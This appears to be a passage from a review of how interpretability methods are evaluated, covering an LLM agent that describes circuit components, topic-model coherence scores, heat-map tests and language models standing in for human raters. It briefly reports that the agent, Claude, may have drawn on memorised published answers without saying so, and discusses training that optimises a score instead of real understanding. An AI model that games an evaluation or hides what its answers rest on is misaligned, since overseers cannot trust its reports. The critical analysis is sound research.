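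Many of the components were attention heads. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, an attention head collects information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others. In the published analyses, researchers had described what the heads do and grouped heads with the same function. For example, "name movers" copy Mary's name to the end of the sentence.

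Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and wrote a description. Claude then sorted the components into groups. A judge model, GPT-5, tried to match the agent's descriptions to the published ones. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its description in a single step.

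One disagreement was about a head in the model Pythia-160M that the published analysis called a "previous-token head", meaning that it takes its information from the token just before. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text, it gave the previous token the most weight in only 42 percent of cases. The original label was based on sentences like the one about Mary and John, so it may be accurate for those sentences but a poor description of the head in general.

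The researchers found a wider spread in a task where the model has to recall which object is in which box. The published analysis had grouped 40 attention heads together as the ones that fetch the correct object. Across 500 examples, one of these heads gave the correct object the most weight 90 percent of the time, and another did so 2 percent of the time. Because a head's weights don't fully show its effect, the researchers also ran two other tests, and some heads fitted the description poorly on those too.

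The agent, Claude, may also have known some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the published heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and its descriptions mostly avoided the published terms, so the researchers could easily have missed that it knew the circuit. On the task with the boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but still guessed a similar mechanism.

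One test of how much the agent, Claude, relied on memory mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70 percent of the results were shuffled, so memory alone cannot explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Claude might have been filling the gaps from memory or finding the real pattern despite the noise, and the experiment can't show which.

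### Scoring groups by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, putting one in the other's place should make little difference to the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where each head looks and, separately, the weights that determine what information it passes on. After each swap, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token, *P*, with its probabilities before the swap, *Q*:

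JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

*M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and the sums run over all possible next tokens. This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when a swap changes nothing. The distance between two heads is the average of its square root over the two kinds of swap:

distance = ½ (√JSD_where + √JSD_what)

Suppose the model gives Mary 90 percent and John 10 percent, and swapping the attention patterns of two heads changes this to 60 and 40. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, using logarithms to base 2, is about 0.30. If swapping what the heads pass on gives 0.10, the distance between the heads is 0.20.

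The researchers then use these distances to calculate a silhouette score, which measures how well each head fits its group. For each head, *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). A head with *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.30 scores 0.33. If it were in the other group, the two distances would swap and it would score −0.33. The table shows the average over all heads for five of the tasks. The agent produced fifteen groupings for each task, and the last column shows the best of them.

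| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John (GPT-2) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John (Pythia) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than the random ones on every task, which suggests that the score measures something real. The agent's groupings scored between the two on average. Its best grouping beat the experts' on three tasks, but the best of fifteen attempts has an advantage over a single published grouping. Even the experts' groups scored low on a scale that goes up to 1, so heads in the same group were only loosely interchangeable.

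The score assesses the grouping but not the descriptions, so a correct group with a false description would still score well. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable, even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

### Why a score still needs people

Haklay and colleagues designed their score to work without experts, but they supported it partly by checking whether the agent's groupings that scored higher were also closer to the experts' groupings. The rank correlation was positive on all five tasks, ranging from 0.74 for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 to 0.03 in Pythia, where it was indistinguishable from zero.

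Singh and colleagues ran no human experiments, and their stated aim was to make models interpretable to AI agents. A score of 0.71 shows that GPT-4o can often predict a model's behavior from its description, but not whether Ana or a loan officer could. Measuring how well judge models agree with people requires human data.

Once people have validated an automatic score, it can run thousands of times without them. Relying on a single validation is reasonable as long as the new models resemble those in the validation study. It is much less safe when the score is a training target, because training then favours whatever raises the score, including changes that don't help anyone understand the model.

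Suppose the bank rewards its learning algorithm for shallow trees and lets it write its own questions. The algorithm could replace Ana's tree with a single question: does the applicant either have debts above 40 percent of income and less than five years in the job, or have lower debts and a missed payment? The bank refuses the applicant if the answer is yes and approves them otherwise. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, and the tree's depth falls from two to one. But a reader still has to keep track of the same three facts, now in one long sentence. An earlier experiment that found shallow trees easier to follow would have used trees with simple questions, so it wouldn't justify the better score.

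To guard against a similar problem, Singh and colleagues told the coding agent not to write the test answers into the model's description, and they kept 157 of their 200 questions out of the development process. The new models also did well on these held-out questions, so their scores probably didn't come just from answers written into the descriptions. However, GPT-4o was the standard judge, so the descriptions might suit GPT-4o better than other readers. The researchers also gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents, whose results on a benchmark improved by 8 to 73 percent. This suggests that the models are useful to other AI systems, although GPT-4o also graded those results, by comparing them with experts' analyses.

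Developers face the same risk when they reward a language model for written reasoning that looks readable. In each case, the original human data are least informative about the models that training produces, so people have to test those models again.

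## Topic models: intruder words and coherence scores

Researchers validated an automatic score for topic models against human judgement, then used the score alone for years on models unlike those in the validation. They later went back to check it.

A topic model looks for themes in a large collection of documents without being given a list of themes. The user usually chooses the number of topics. The model gives every word a probability in each topic, but users normally see only the five or ten most probable words. It also estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. For example, a bank that ran a topic model on its complaint letters might get a topic whose most probable words are "mortgage, rate, payment, fixed, term", and an estimate that one letter is 70 percent about that topic. The bank has no list of correct topics to compare the results with, so the test has no oracle.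 But the topics are useful only if someone can tell what they are about.

### The intruder test

Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by held-out likelihood. They fitted a model to most of the documents and calculated how probable it made the words in the rest. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, objected that this ignores the topics themselves. They devised a test called word intrusion, which works as follows:

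1. Pick a topic and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. The second condition stops people from spotting the intruder just because it is a rare word.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask several people which one doesn't belong.
4. Calculate the share of people who pick the intruder, which Chang and colleagues call model precision.

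If the words are "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple" as the intruder. If they are "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. One topic from New York Times articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis", which the model had put in the topic, so at most one found the real intruder.

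A second test, topic intrusion, checks whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. People read a document's title and first few sentences, then try to pick the intruder from four topics. Three are the topics to which the model assigns the highest probability for that document, and the intruder is one to which it assigns a low probability.

Chang and colleagues applied both tests to three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Of the three, the correlated topic model usually had the best held-out likelihood. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it ranked the words that appeared in unseen articles 852nd on average out of about 15,000, compared with 930th for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model. Yet people did worst on the correlated model's topics. Across all the models, better likelihood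 tended to go with lower model precision.

Chang and colleagues noted that the test may explain part of the correlated model's poor result. The model finds related topics, so an intruder taken from another topic may be close in meaning to the words around it. Even so, the results did not support using likelihood as a proxy for interpretability, and Chang and colleagues suggested looking for a computed quantity that could simulate people's judgements.

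### Replacing the raters with a formula

In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (2010), Newman, Lau and colleagues compared 15 automatic scores with human ratings of topics. Nine people rated 237 topics from news articles and books on a three-point scale from useless to useful. The most consistent score was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear close together in Wikipedia than they would by chance. Its rank correlation with the ratings was between 0.74 and 0.78. The correlation between one rater and the other eight was between 0.73 and 0.82, so PMI agreed with the group about as well as a single rater did.

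PMI gives higher scores to rare words. To reduce this bias, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, used a normalised version, NPMI:

NPMI(A, B) = log(P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B))) / −log P(A, B)

P(A) is the probability that a text contains word A, and P(A, B) is the probability that it contains both A and B. The score approaches −1 for words that never appear together, is 0 for words that appear together as often as they would by chance, and is 1 for words that only appear together.

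Suppose the bank has 10,000 complaint letters. "Mortgage" appears in 500 of them, "rate" in 400, and both in 200, so the probabilities are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. If the words occurred independently, both would appear in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 of the letters. They appear together ten times as often as that, so the score is log(10) / −log(0.02) = 2.30 / 3.91, or about 0.59.

Suppose the topic also contains an intruder, "password". It appears in 500 letters, 25 of which also contain "mortgage". By chance, the two words would appear together in 0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 25 letters, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pair scores 0. If "password" and "rate" appear together in 20 letters, that pair scores 0 too. A topic's coherence score is the sum or average of the scores of all its word pairs. Here, adding the intruder reduces the average from 0.59 to 0.20.

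To keep the arithmetic simple, this example counts two words as appearing together if they occur anywhere in the same letter. The version that Lau and colleagues validated counts them only if they fall within a short window of text, usually ten words, and takes its counts from a much larger collection, such as the whole of Wikipedia.

Lau and colleagues compared NPMI with people's ratings of the topics in Chang and colleagues' experiment. They also automated the intruder test by training a program to find the intruder from how often the words appear together. The program needs no human labels because the researchers know which word they added. The table shows Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

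| Comparison | Whole models | Single topics | Agreement among people on single topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI and human ratings | 0.84 to 0.98 | 0.64 to 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.63 |
| Automated and human intruder tests | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

The correlations for whole models were a strong reason to replace human raters with automatic scores, since researchers mostly wanted to know which model was better, but each correlation comes from only nine models. Both the scores and the human tests were much less reliable for single topics. The correlation between people's ratings and their success at finding intruders was about 0.65. The two can differ because one odd word in a topic barely affects its rating but can make people fail the intruder test. For example, people rated one topic about business as highly coherent, but only a quarter of them found its intruder, and many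 picked "loch", an odd word that the model had included in the topic.

### Forty papers without a human evaluation

Topic models based on neural networks became popular in the following years, and their developers usually reported better coherence scores than LDA's. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that introduced such models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, and none had systematically tested this with people. NPMI was the most common score. Only ten papers stated which collection of texts they had counted words in, although the choice affects how well NPMI tracks people's judgements. Several counted words over whole documents, as in the mortgage example, although nobody had validated this method.

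Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model, on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the version with the highest NPMI coherence score. For each topic, at least 15 online workers gave a rating from one to three and took the intruder test. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that the eight people per topic used by Chang and colleagues were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

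Dirichlet-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI scores, and LDA came second. On Wikipedia, Dirichlet-VAE averaged 0.256 and LDA averaged 0.156. The models differed much less when people judged them. Average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8, and people found the intruder 70 to 80 percent of the time. Dirichlet-VAE did better on the intruder test, but LDA got better ratings.

The rank correlation between NPMI and people's judgements of single topics was between 0.17 and 0.48, well below what Lau and colleagues had found. The different correlation measure probably doesn't explain the drop, because Lau and colleagues had observed that rank correlations tend to be higher on this task.

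To estimate how often a coherence score would mislead a researcher, Hoyle and colleagues drew two sets of 50 topics at random from the 150 that the three models had produced for each collection. They treated the sets as the output of two competing models and checked whether they differed significantly in their automatic scores and in their human judgements. They repeated this 1,000 times. When NPMI showed a significant difference, people's judgements showed no meaningful difference in 31 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the task and the texts. The lowest rate for any score was 19 percent, for a related score called C_v.

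The table shows some of the topics where NPMI and people disagreed most. All are from the New York Times.

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
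| city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports. They nearly always appear together, so NPMI is high, but most people don't know them. People said they were familiar with the words more than 90 percent of the time for LDA and the Embedded Topic Model, but only 70 percent of the time for Dirichlet-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers of people who didn't know the words, Dirichlet-VAE's results improved substantially, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

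The second topic comes from property listings. Someone who knows that the newspaper prints these listings can see why "taxes" belongs with "bedroom", but an online worker who sees only the words may not. Hoyle and colleagues therefore doubt the human tests too. The people who use topic models usually know their documents well, and a financial analyst might find the first topic clear.

### Why the validation did not carry over

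Lau and colleagues validated NPMI on LDA and two other topic models from the same generation. Neural topic models differ from these in ways that affect the score.

Newer topic models produce more topics made of rare words, and NPMI only partly removes PMI's bias towards such words. Suppose two technical terms appear in 50 and 40 of the bank's letters, and both appear in 20. The proportions are the same as for "mortgage" and "rate", but each count is a tenth as large. PMI doubles from 2.30 to 4.61, while NPMI rises from 0.59 to 0.74. A model can therefore score higher if its topics contain more obscure words, even though fewer readers will understand them. This bias may have been too small to matter in the older models.

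Many neural models also start from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors already contain much of the information that NPMI measures. Hoyle and colleagues warned that a model with access to these vectors could get a high NPMI score without explaining the documents well.

Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, had already built an extreme example of coherent topics that describe documents badly. They used word vectors trained on Google News to group similar words into 100 clusters, and treated each cluster as a topic. One was "prohibited, forbid, prohibiting, prohibits, violated". The clusters were coherent because their words had similar meanings. On Associated Press articles, the clusters had an NPMI of 0.18, the highest of the five models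 tested, compared with 0.16 for LDA. But when people had to pick the topic that didn't belong to a document, they succeeded 39 percent of the time with the clusters and 84 percent with LDA. Guessing would give 25 percent.

The cluster model also scored misleadingly well on a measure based on human answers. Chang and colleagues scored topic intrusion by comparing the probability the model gives the true intruder with the probability it gives the topic a person picked. The best possible score is zero. The cluster model gives all topics nearly the same probability, so its score is close to zero whatever people pick, and it ranked best of the five.

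Finally, developers were using NPMI for finer comparisons than its validation supported. A correlation over nine models shows that NPMI can separate good models from bad ones, but not that it can rank two models of similar quality. Developers also often chose their models' settings by NPMI, so they were optimizing for the score itself. Hoyle and colleagues' experiment can't separate these causes. Their simulated comparisons mixed topics from LDA with topics from the neural models, so NPMI might have misled researchers about small differences between older models as well.

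### Language models as raters

A large language model can take the same tests as a person, rating a topic from one to three or picking out the intruder. Researchers have also given language models intruder tests to assess features inside networks. *Re-visiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that language models' judgements of topics correlated more strongly with people's than the existing automatic scores did.

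Developers soon began to use language models in place of human raters. *S2WTM* (2025) introduces a neural topic model and uses GPT-4's ratings and intruder tests as a "proxy for human interpretability". The model's topics got an average rating of 2.7 out of 3, the highest of the models compared. This is better evidence than NPMI if GPT-4 judges the new topics as people would, but the same assumption was wrong for NPMI. GPT-4 could also make different errors from NPMI. A language model probably recognises "otc" and "qtr" as financial abbreviations, so it might approve of topics that most readers can't follow.

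The choice between NPMI and a language model can reverse a result. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compares the two over 90 versions of a topic model for each of three collections. The rank correlation between NPMI and the language model's ratings was 0.55 on one collection but −0.34 on a collection of legal texts, where versions that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other. Without human ratings of the same topics, we can't tell from these figures which measure was wrong.

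Other studies have compared automatic scores with people's judgments. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) uses a language model to list the main words of each document, then measures how far a topic model's words differ from them. These scores had correlations between 0.50 and 0.68 with scores based on words chosen by people. In *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026), which covers topics that change over time, the correlation between a traditional coherence score and people's ratings varied between models and collections, and in one case was 0.007.

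A single rating leaves out much of what people get from a topic. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), a language model gave its top rating to both a topic about parsing and one about Russia. The paper argues that the equal ratings don't make the topics equally interpretable. The ratings also didn't measure how differently people labelled a topic or how useful it was for exploring the documents.

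### Topics in the philosophy of science

Most of the human tests used newspapers and encyclopedias, whose vocabulary is familiar to ordinary readers. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) used 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals, published between 1931 and 2017. The raters were ten philosophy undergraduates who had studied the subject. Five took the intruder test and five took a new test, both on topics from six kinds of model.

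Choosing between Top2Vec and BERTopic by C_v coherence would have meant picking the model whose topics made less sense to the students. Both models group documents by their vectors, but they pick topic words differently. Top2Vec had the highest C_v scores, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but did worst on the intruder test, where students found 69 percent of the intruders. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_v scores, between 0.52 and 0.62, but did best on the intruder test, where students found 90 percent of the intruders.

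Students were slightly worse at finding intruders that were close in meaning to the topic's words, and BERTopic and Top2Vec probably had easier intruders than some other models. Adjusting for this didn't change the order of the models, but the uncertainty for each model was large. The study is therefore better evidence of a mismatch between C_v and the students' judgements than of which model is best.

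The intruder test checks each topic separately, so a model could pass it with 50 coherent topics that are all about the same thing. Developers usually check for this with topic diversity, the number of different words in the topics' word lists divided by the total number of words. If ten topics of ten words each contain 90 different words, their diversity is 0.90. This measure doesn't detect topics that express the same meaning in different words. For example, the bank could get one topic with "mortgage, repayment, lender" and another with "loan, instalment, bank".

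Prouteau and colleagues' new test, Topic Word Mixing, measures whether topics seem distinct to people. Students saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two. Half the tasks showed the top eight words from a single topic. The other half showed the top four words from each of two topics, which the researchers chose to be close in meaning to make the task harder. Four of the eight words were in bold. When there were two topics, the bold words were the four from one of them, so students didn't have to sort the words themselves. When there was only one topic, the bold words were chosen at random.

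Top2Vec did best on the mixing test and also had the highest diversity, between 0.98 and 1. For other models, diversity only partly matched the students' results. One model had lower diversity than a closely related one, but students found its topics easier to tell apart. The students agreed with one another much less on the mixing test (0.27) than on the intruder test (0.69), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Prouteau and colleagues suspect that the mixing test partly measures coherence, because eight words from one muddled topic can look like a mixture of two.

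## Explanations of single predictions: proxy metrics, people and language models as stand-ins

Many explanations concern a single output of a model. For an image, the explanation is commonly a heat map, which marks the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most. If a network labels a photograph "basketball", the heat map may mark the ball. It may instead mark the court, as in an example from *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), and the viewer then learns that the network relies on the surroundings. For a loan application, the equivalent explanation lists the inputs and gives a number for how far each one pushed the output towards approval or refusal.

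The simplest heat maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation also works back from the output to the pixels, but discards negative values along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the neurons of the previous layer and repeats this until every pixel has a share. The three methods can mark different pixels for the same image and network, so researchers need a way to choose between them.

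### Removing pixels and scrambling weights

One proxy metric, deletion, measures comprehensiveness by removing the marked parts of the image one at a time:

1. Record the network's score for its output on the full image.
2. Rank the parts of the image from most to least important according to the heat map.
3. Replace the most important part with noise and record how far the score has fallen.
4. Do the same with the next part, and so on, then average the falls.

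Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "lizard", and a heat map ranks four patches by importance. Replacing them with noise one by one in that order lowers the score to 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, an average fall of 0.675 from the original score. A second heat map ranks the same patches differently, and the score falls to 0.80, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10, an average fall of 0.425. By this metric the first map is more faithful, because it places the patches that the network relied on nearer the top of its ranking. The result also depends on the noise. If the network was not trained on photographs with noisy patches, its score may fall partly because the altered picture is unfamiliar.

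Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a different check. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, erasing what the network learned should change the map. The tester makes a heat map, replaces the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, and makes another. The tester then does the same to each earlier layer in turn, until no learned weights are left. If the maps still look like the original, as measured for example by the rank correlation between their pixels, they can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

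Failing this check is strong evidence against a heat map. Passing it proves little, because changing the weights would also change the output of a method that merely turned them into meaningless specks.

Both checks test faithfulness without involving a viewer. If the network relies on the basketball court, a map that marks the court does well on deletion whether or not anyone notices what it marks. A heat map also shows which parts of the image the network used, but not which properties of those parts. If the map marks a lizard, the network could be using the animal's colour or its shape, and deletion gives the same score either way.

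### Recognising faces through a heat map

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), Biessmann and Refiano tested whether a machine score could predict which heat maps help people. Sixty-two online workers saw partly hidden photographs of angry or happy faces. The heat map determined which pixels were visible, starting with the top 5 percent and rising in ten steps to 60 percent. At each step, people answered "angry", "happy" or "I don't know". Each person saw ten faces with each of three heat-map methods, for a total of 300 images.

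People answered "I don't know" 1,197 times out of 1,860 with 6 percent of the pixels visible, but they all recognised the expression with 60 percent visible. Between these levels, they were most accurate with guided backpropagation, then with layer-wise relevance propagation, and least accurate with the plain gradient. With 6 to 15 percent of the pixels visible, they were almost twice as likely to give an answer with guided backpropagation as with the gradient.

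For the machine score, Biessmann and Refiano gave the same partly hidden faces to the network and measured how well it recognised the expressions. This test keeps the marked pixels instead of removing them, so it is closer to a sufficiency test than to a deletion test. It produced no clear ranking of the methods. In most of the ten steps they did not differ significantly, and the gradient sometimes came first, although people had done worst with it.

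Biessmann and Refiano conclude that such scores do not represent what makes an explanation useful to people. Their results support this for the score they used, but the network they tested it on was a poor choice. According to the figures in their 2019 account, the network was right on about 59 percent of 114 images, while answering "happy" every time would have been right on 61 percent. The score may have failed to distinguish between the methods because the network could hardly tell the expressions apart.

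The human test is also flawed, because people had to recognise the face rather than predict the network's output. A heat map that left the outlines of the eyes and mouth visible would do well even if the network used neither. This is a particular concern for guided backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps changed little when they randomised a network's upper layers. The maps that helped people most may therefore have contained little information about what the network had learned.

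On images that the network got wrong, people gave the same wrong answer as the network more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. This also suggests that being helpful and being informative are different. Biessmann and Refiano take the result as evidence that intuitive explanations lead people to repeat a model's mistakes. It may partly be because people with guided backpropagation said "I don't know" less often, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

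### A language model as the participant

A better test of understanding is whether people can predict the model's output, as in the experiments with small models. But comparing many explanation methods this way requires many participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the participant instead.

They apply this to networks that classify texts, for example by assigning a short biography to a profession. The explanations consist of concepts, which are patterns in the network's internal activity. Each concept gets a description, such as the five words that activate it most strongly, and a number for its importance to the output. The test has three phases:

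1. The language model reads a description of the task. It may also get a list of the concepts that matter most for each profession.
2. It sees some biographies with the network's outputs, perhaps along with the concepts that mattered in each case.
3. It predicts the network's outputs for new biographies, without any explanations.

The third phase must omit explanations because they could reveal the answer. A reader who learns that the concept "surgery, hospital, operating" counted strongly towards the output can guess "surgeon" without understanding the network. The score is the share of new biographies for which the language model correctly predicts the network's output. If it gets 60 percent right with examples alone and 70 percent right after also seeing explanations, the explanations raised the score by ten percentage points. The comparison with examples alone is necessary because a language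 model can often guess a person's profession without help.

Scores from different texts and networks aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues rank the explanation methods separately for each combination of settings and count each ranking as a vote. One method beats another if it ranks higher in more of these votes than it ranks lower, and the method that beats the most others comes first. This lets them combine very different experiments, but it ignores how much better one method scored than another. They therefore also tested the average differences in accuracy, most of which were statistically significant.

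Running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the participant cost around $7. The best method overall for finding concepts was non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents the network's activity as a sum of parts with no negative amounts. Poché and colleagues show an example where another method did better on several proxy metrics but produced less useful concepts, so the simulated test and proxy metrics can rank methods differently.

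ConSim tests whether explanations help with new inputs in general. Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a version called counterfactual simulatability, which stays close to the decision being explained. The tester changes the original input and asks the reader what the model would do. Ana's false letter fails when the tester clears her payment record. The incomplete letter passes that test but fails when the tester changes her time in the job to six years, so the result depends on which changes the tester makes.

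Poché and colleagues report that different language models rank the methods consistently. The ranking therefore depends less on the choice of model, but the models could agree with one another and still differ from people. To connect their results to human understanding, Poché and colleagues cite De Bona and colleagues (2024), who repeated a study of explanations with language models as the participants.

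De Bona and colleagues used a two-by-two design, with two factors and two versions of each. They measured agreement by checking whether the factors that made a significant difference to people also made one to the language models. The result is encouraging, but Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) point out in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that it comes from one study in one field, and that finding the same effects doesn't directly show which of several methods is best. It is weak evidence for replacing a human ranking with one from thousands of simulated experiments.

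### Thirty-eight people and 38 runs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, asked 38 people and two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral, to predict which of two species of iris a flower was from four measurements. They ran each language model 38 times to match the number of people. In two of the three conditions, the task also included an explanation of a network's output. One type of explanation listed the importance of each measurement, calculated with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single input. The other showed similar flowers from the training data. The third condition had no explanation.

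The people and both language models also rated the explanations from one to five on five statements, such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." For all of them, ratings differed significantly between having an explanation and having none. GPT-4o's ratings also differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation on all five statements, while people's did not on any. A researcher using GPT-4o in place of people would have reported a preference that the human data don't support.

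GPT-4o's predictions also differed from people's. People's accuracy depended on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not differ significantly between the three conditions. This may be because the instructions included each species' average measurements. In one example, the flower's petal was 5.6 centimetres long, and the averages were 5.6 for one species and 4.3 for the other. A language model that is good at comparing numbers could answer without the explanation, even though the instructions told it to rely on the explanation alone. If GPT-4o did this, its accuracy does not show whether the explanation would help someone who needs it.

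GPT-4o's ratings also varied much less than people's. Wang and colleagues compared the conditions with the F statistic, which is large when the averages differ a lot relative to the spread of ratings within each condition. It was between 22 and 29 for people and between 5,036 and 6,071 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's values were so high because it gave nearly the same ratings in all 38 runs. Since the runs in effect repeated one opinion, even a tiny difference between conditions could look highly significant.

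### Agreement about qualities or about explanations

In *XAI-ARENA*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from one to seven on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far an explanation helps someone take the right next step). GPT-5.4 took on four roles (developer, data scientist, manager and end user) and produced 17,252 sets of ratings in total.

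For comparison with these ratings, 48 participants rated explanations of a prediction about whether a customer would leave a telephone company. The main comparison used four written explanations, two from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and two from DiCE, which finds small changes to the input that would alter the output. Each was rated on eight qualities, and across the resulting 32 average ratings, the rank correlation between people and GPT-5.4 was 0.69.

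That figure sounds like good agreement about explanations, but it also includes agreement about qualities. Suppose people and a language model rate two letters to Ana like this:

| Letter and quality | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A, clarity | 6 | 5 |
| Letter B, clarity | 5 | 6 |
| Letter A, actionability | 3 | 2 |
| Letter B, actionability | 2 | 3 |

The rank correlation over the four rows is 0.6 because both raters find the letters clearer than they are actionable. But the raters disagree about which letter is clearer and which is more actionable, and the bank needs to know which letter to send.

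The same thing could have raised the correlation in XAI-Arena. GPT-5.4's average ratings over all the written explanations differed widely between qualities, with 5.7 for clarity and 2.9 for actionability. When Fleischhauer and colleagues calculated the correlation for each quality separately, it was 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.39 for clarity. For actionability it was −0.89, so the language model ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order from people. Each of these figures is based on only four explanations, which two unrelated raters would put in the same order by chance about one time in 24. Fleischhauer and colleagues call the separate results exploratory.

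The agreement on faithfulness needs a different kind of caution, because neither the participants nor GPT-5.4 could check whether an explanation was faithful. They saw the explanation but not how the model would react to a changed input. Ana was in the same position when she read that her missed payment was to blame. A high correlation here suggests that people and GPT-5.4 find the same explanations plausible.

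Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness with a version of deletion, and the rank correlation was −0.13. The ratings correlated much more strongly (up to 0.75) with stability, which measures whether slightly different inputs get similar explanations. This could reflect a difference between two methods, since SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also got higher ratings. The instructions gave GPT-5.4 the name of each method, so it could have been rating SHAP's reputation. To test faithfulness, it would be better to change the inputs and measure how the prediction changes than to have a language model rate the explanation.

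GPT-5.4 gave lower ratings in the role of an end user than in the role of a developer, which seems reasonable. But the main comparison with people averaged over all four roles, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4's ratings as an end user resemble those of actual end users.

### Fourteen language models and five human studies

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* is the broadest of these comparisons. Kenny and colleagues adapted five earlier human studies and gave them to 14 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. They looked at what people did with explanations more than at how people rated them:

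- Warren and colleagues taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol. Those who saw which changes would flip the answer got 63.6 percent of new cases right. Those who learned which input was responsible got 61.4 percent, and those without explanations got 59.0 percent.
- Valerie Chen and colleagues had people predict someone's income with the help of an AI system. People did best when they saw similar past cases. With highlighted inputs they did worse than without the AI.
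- Bhattacharya and colleagues asked 70 healthcare professionals to improve a diabetes model by editing its training data. Information about both the data and the model led to better results than either kind alone.
- Herlocker and colleagues asked people how likely they were to see a recommended film, given various reasons for the recommendation.
- Tominaga and colleagues showed people changes that would turn a loan refusal into an approval. People were less willing to make the changes when these were larger.

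Kenny and colleagues could not repeat the studies exactly because some of the original materials no longer existed. They also replaced the blood alcohol formula, which language models probably know, with an invented rule whose inputs were called X1 to X5. For each language model, they calculated the rank correlation between its average results and people's. The last column of the table gives the number of language models whose correlation was above zero throughout the middle 95 percent of results when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers.

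| Task | Items ranked | Average correlation | Lowest and highest | Reliably above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule | 3 | 0.71 | −0.50, 1.00 | 11 of 14 |
| Predicting income with AI advice | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50, 1.00 | 8 of 14 |
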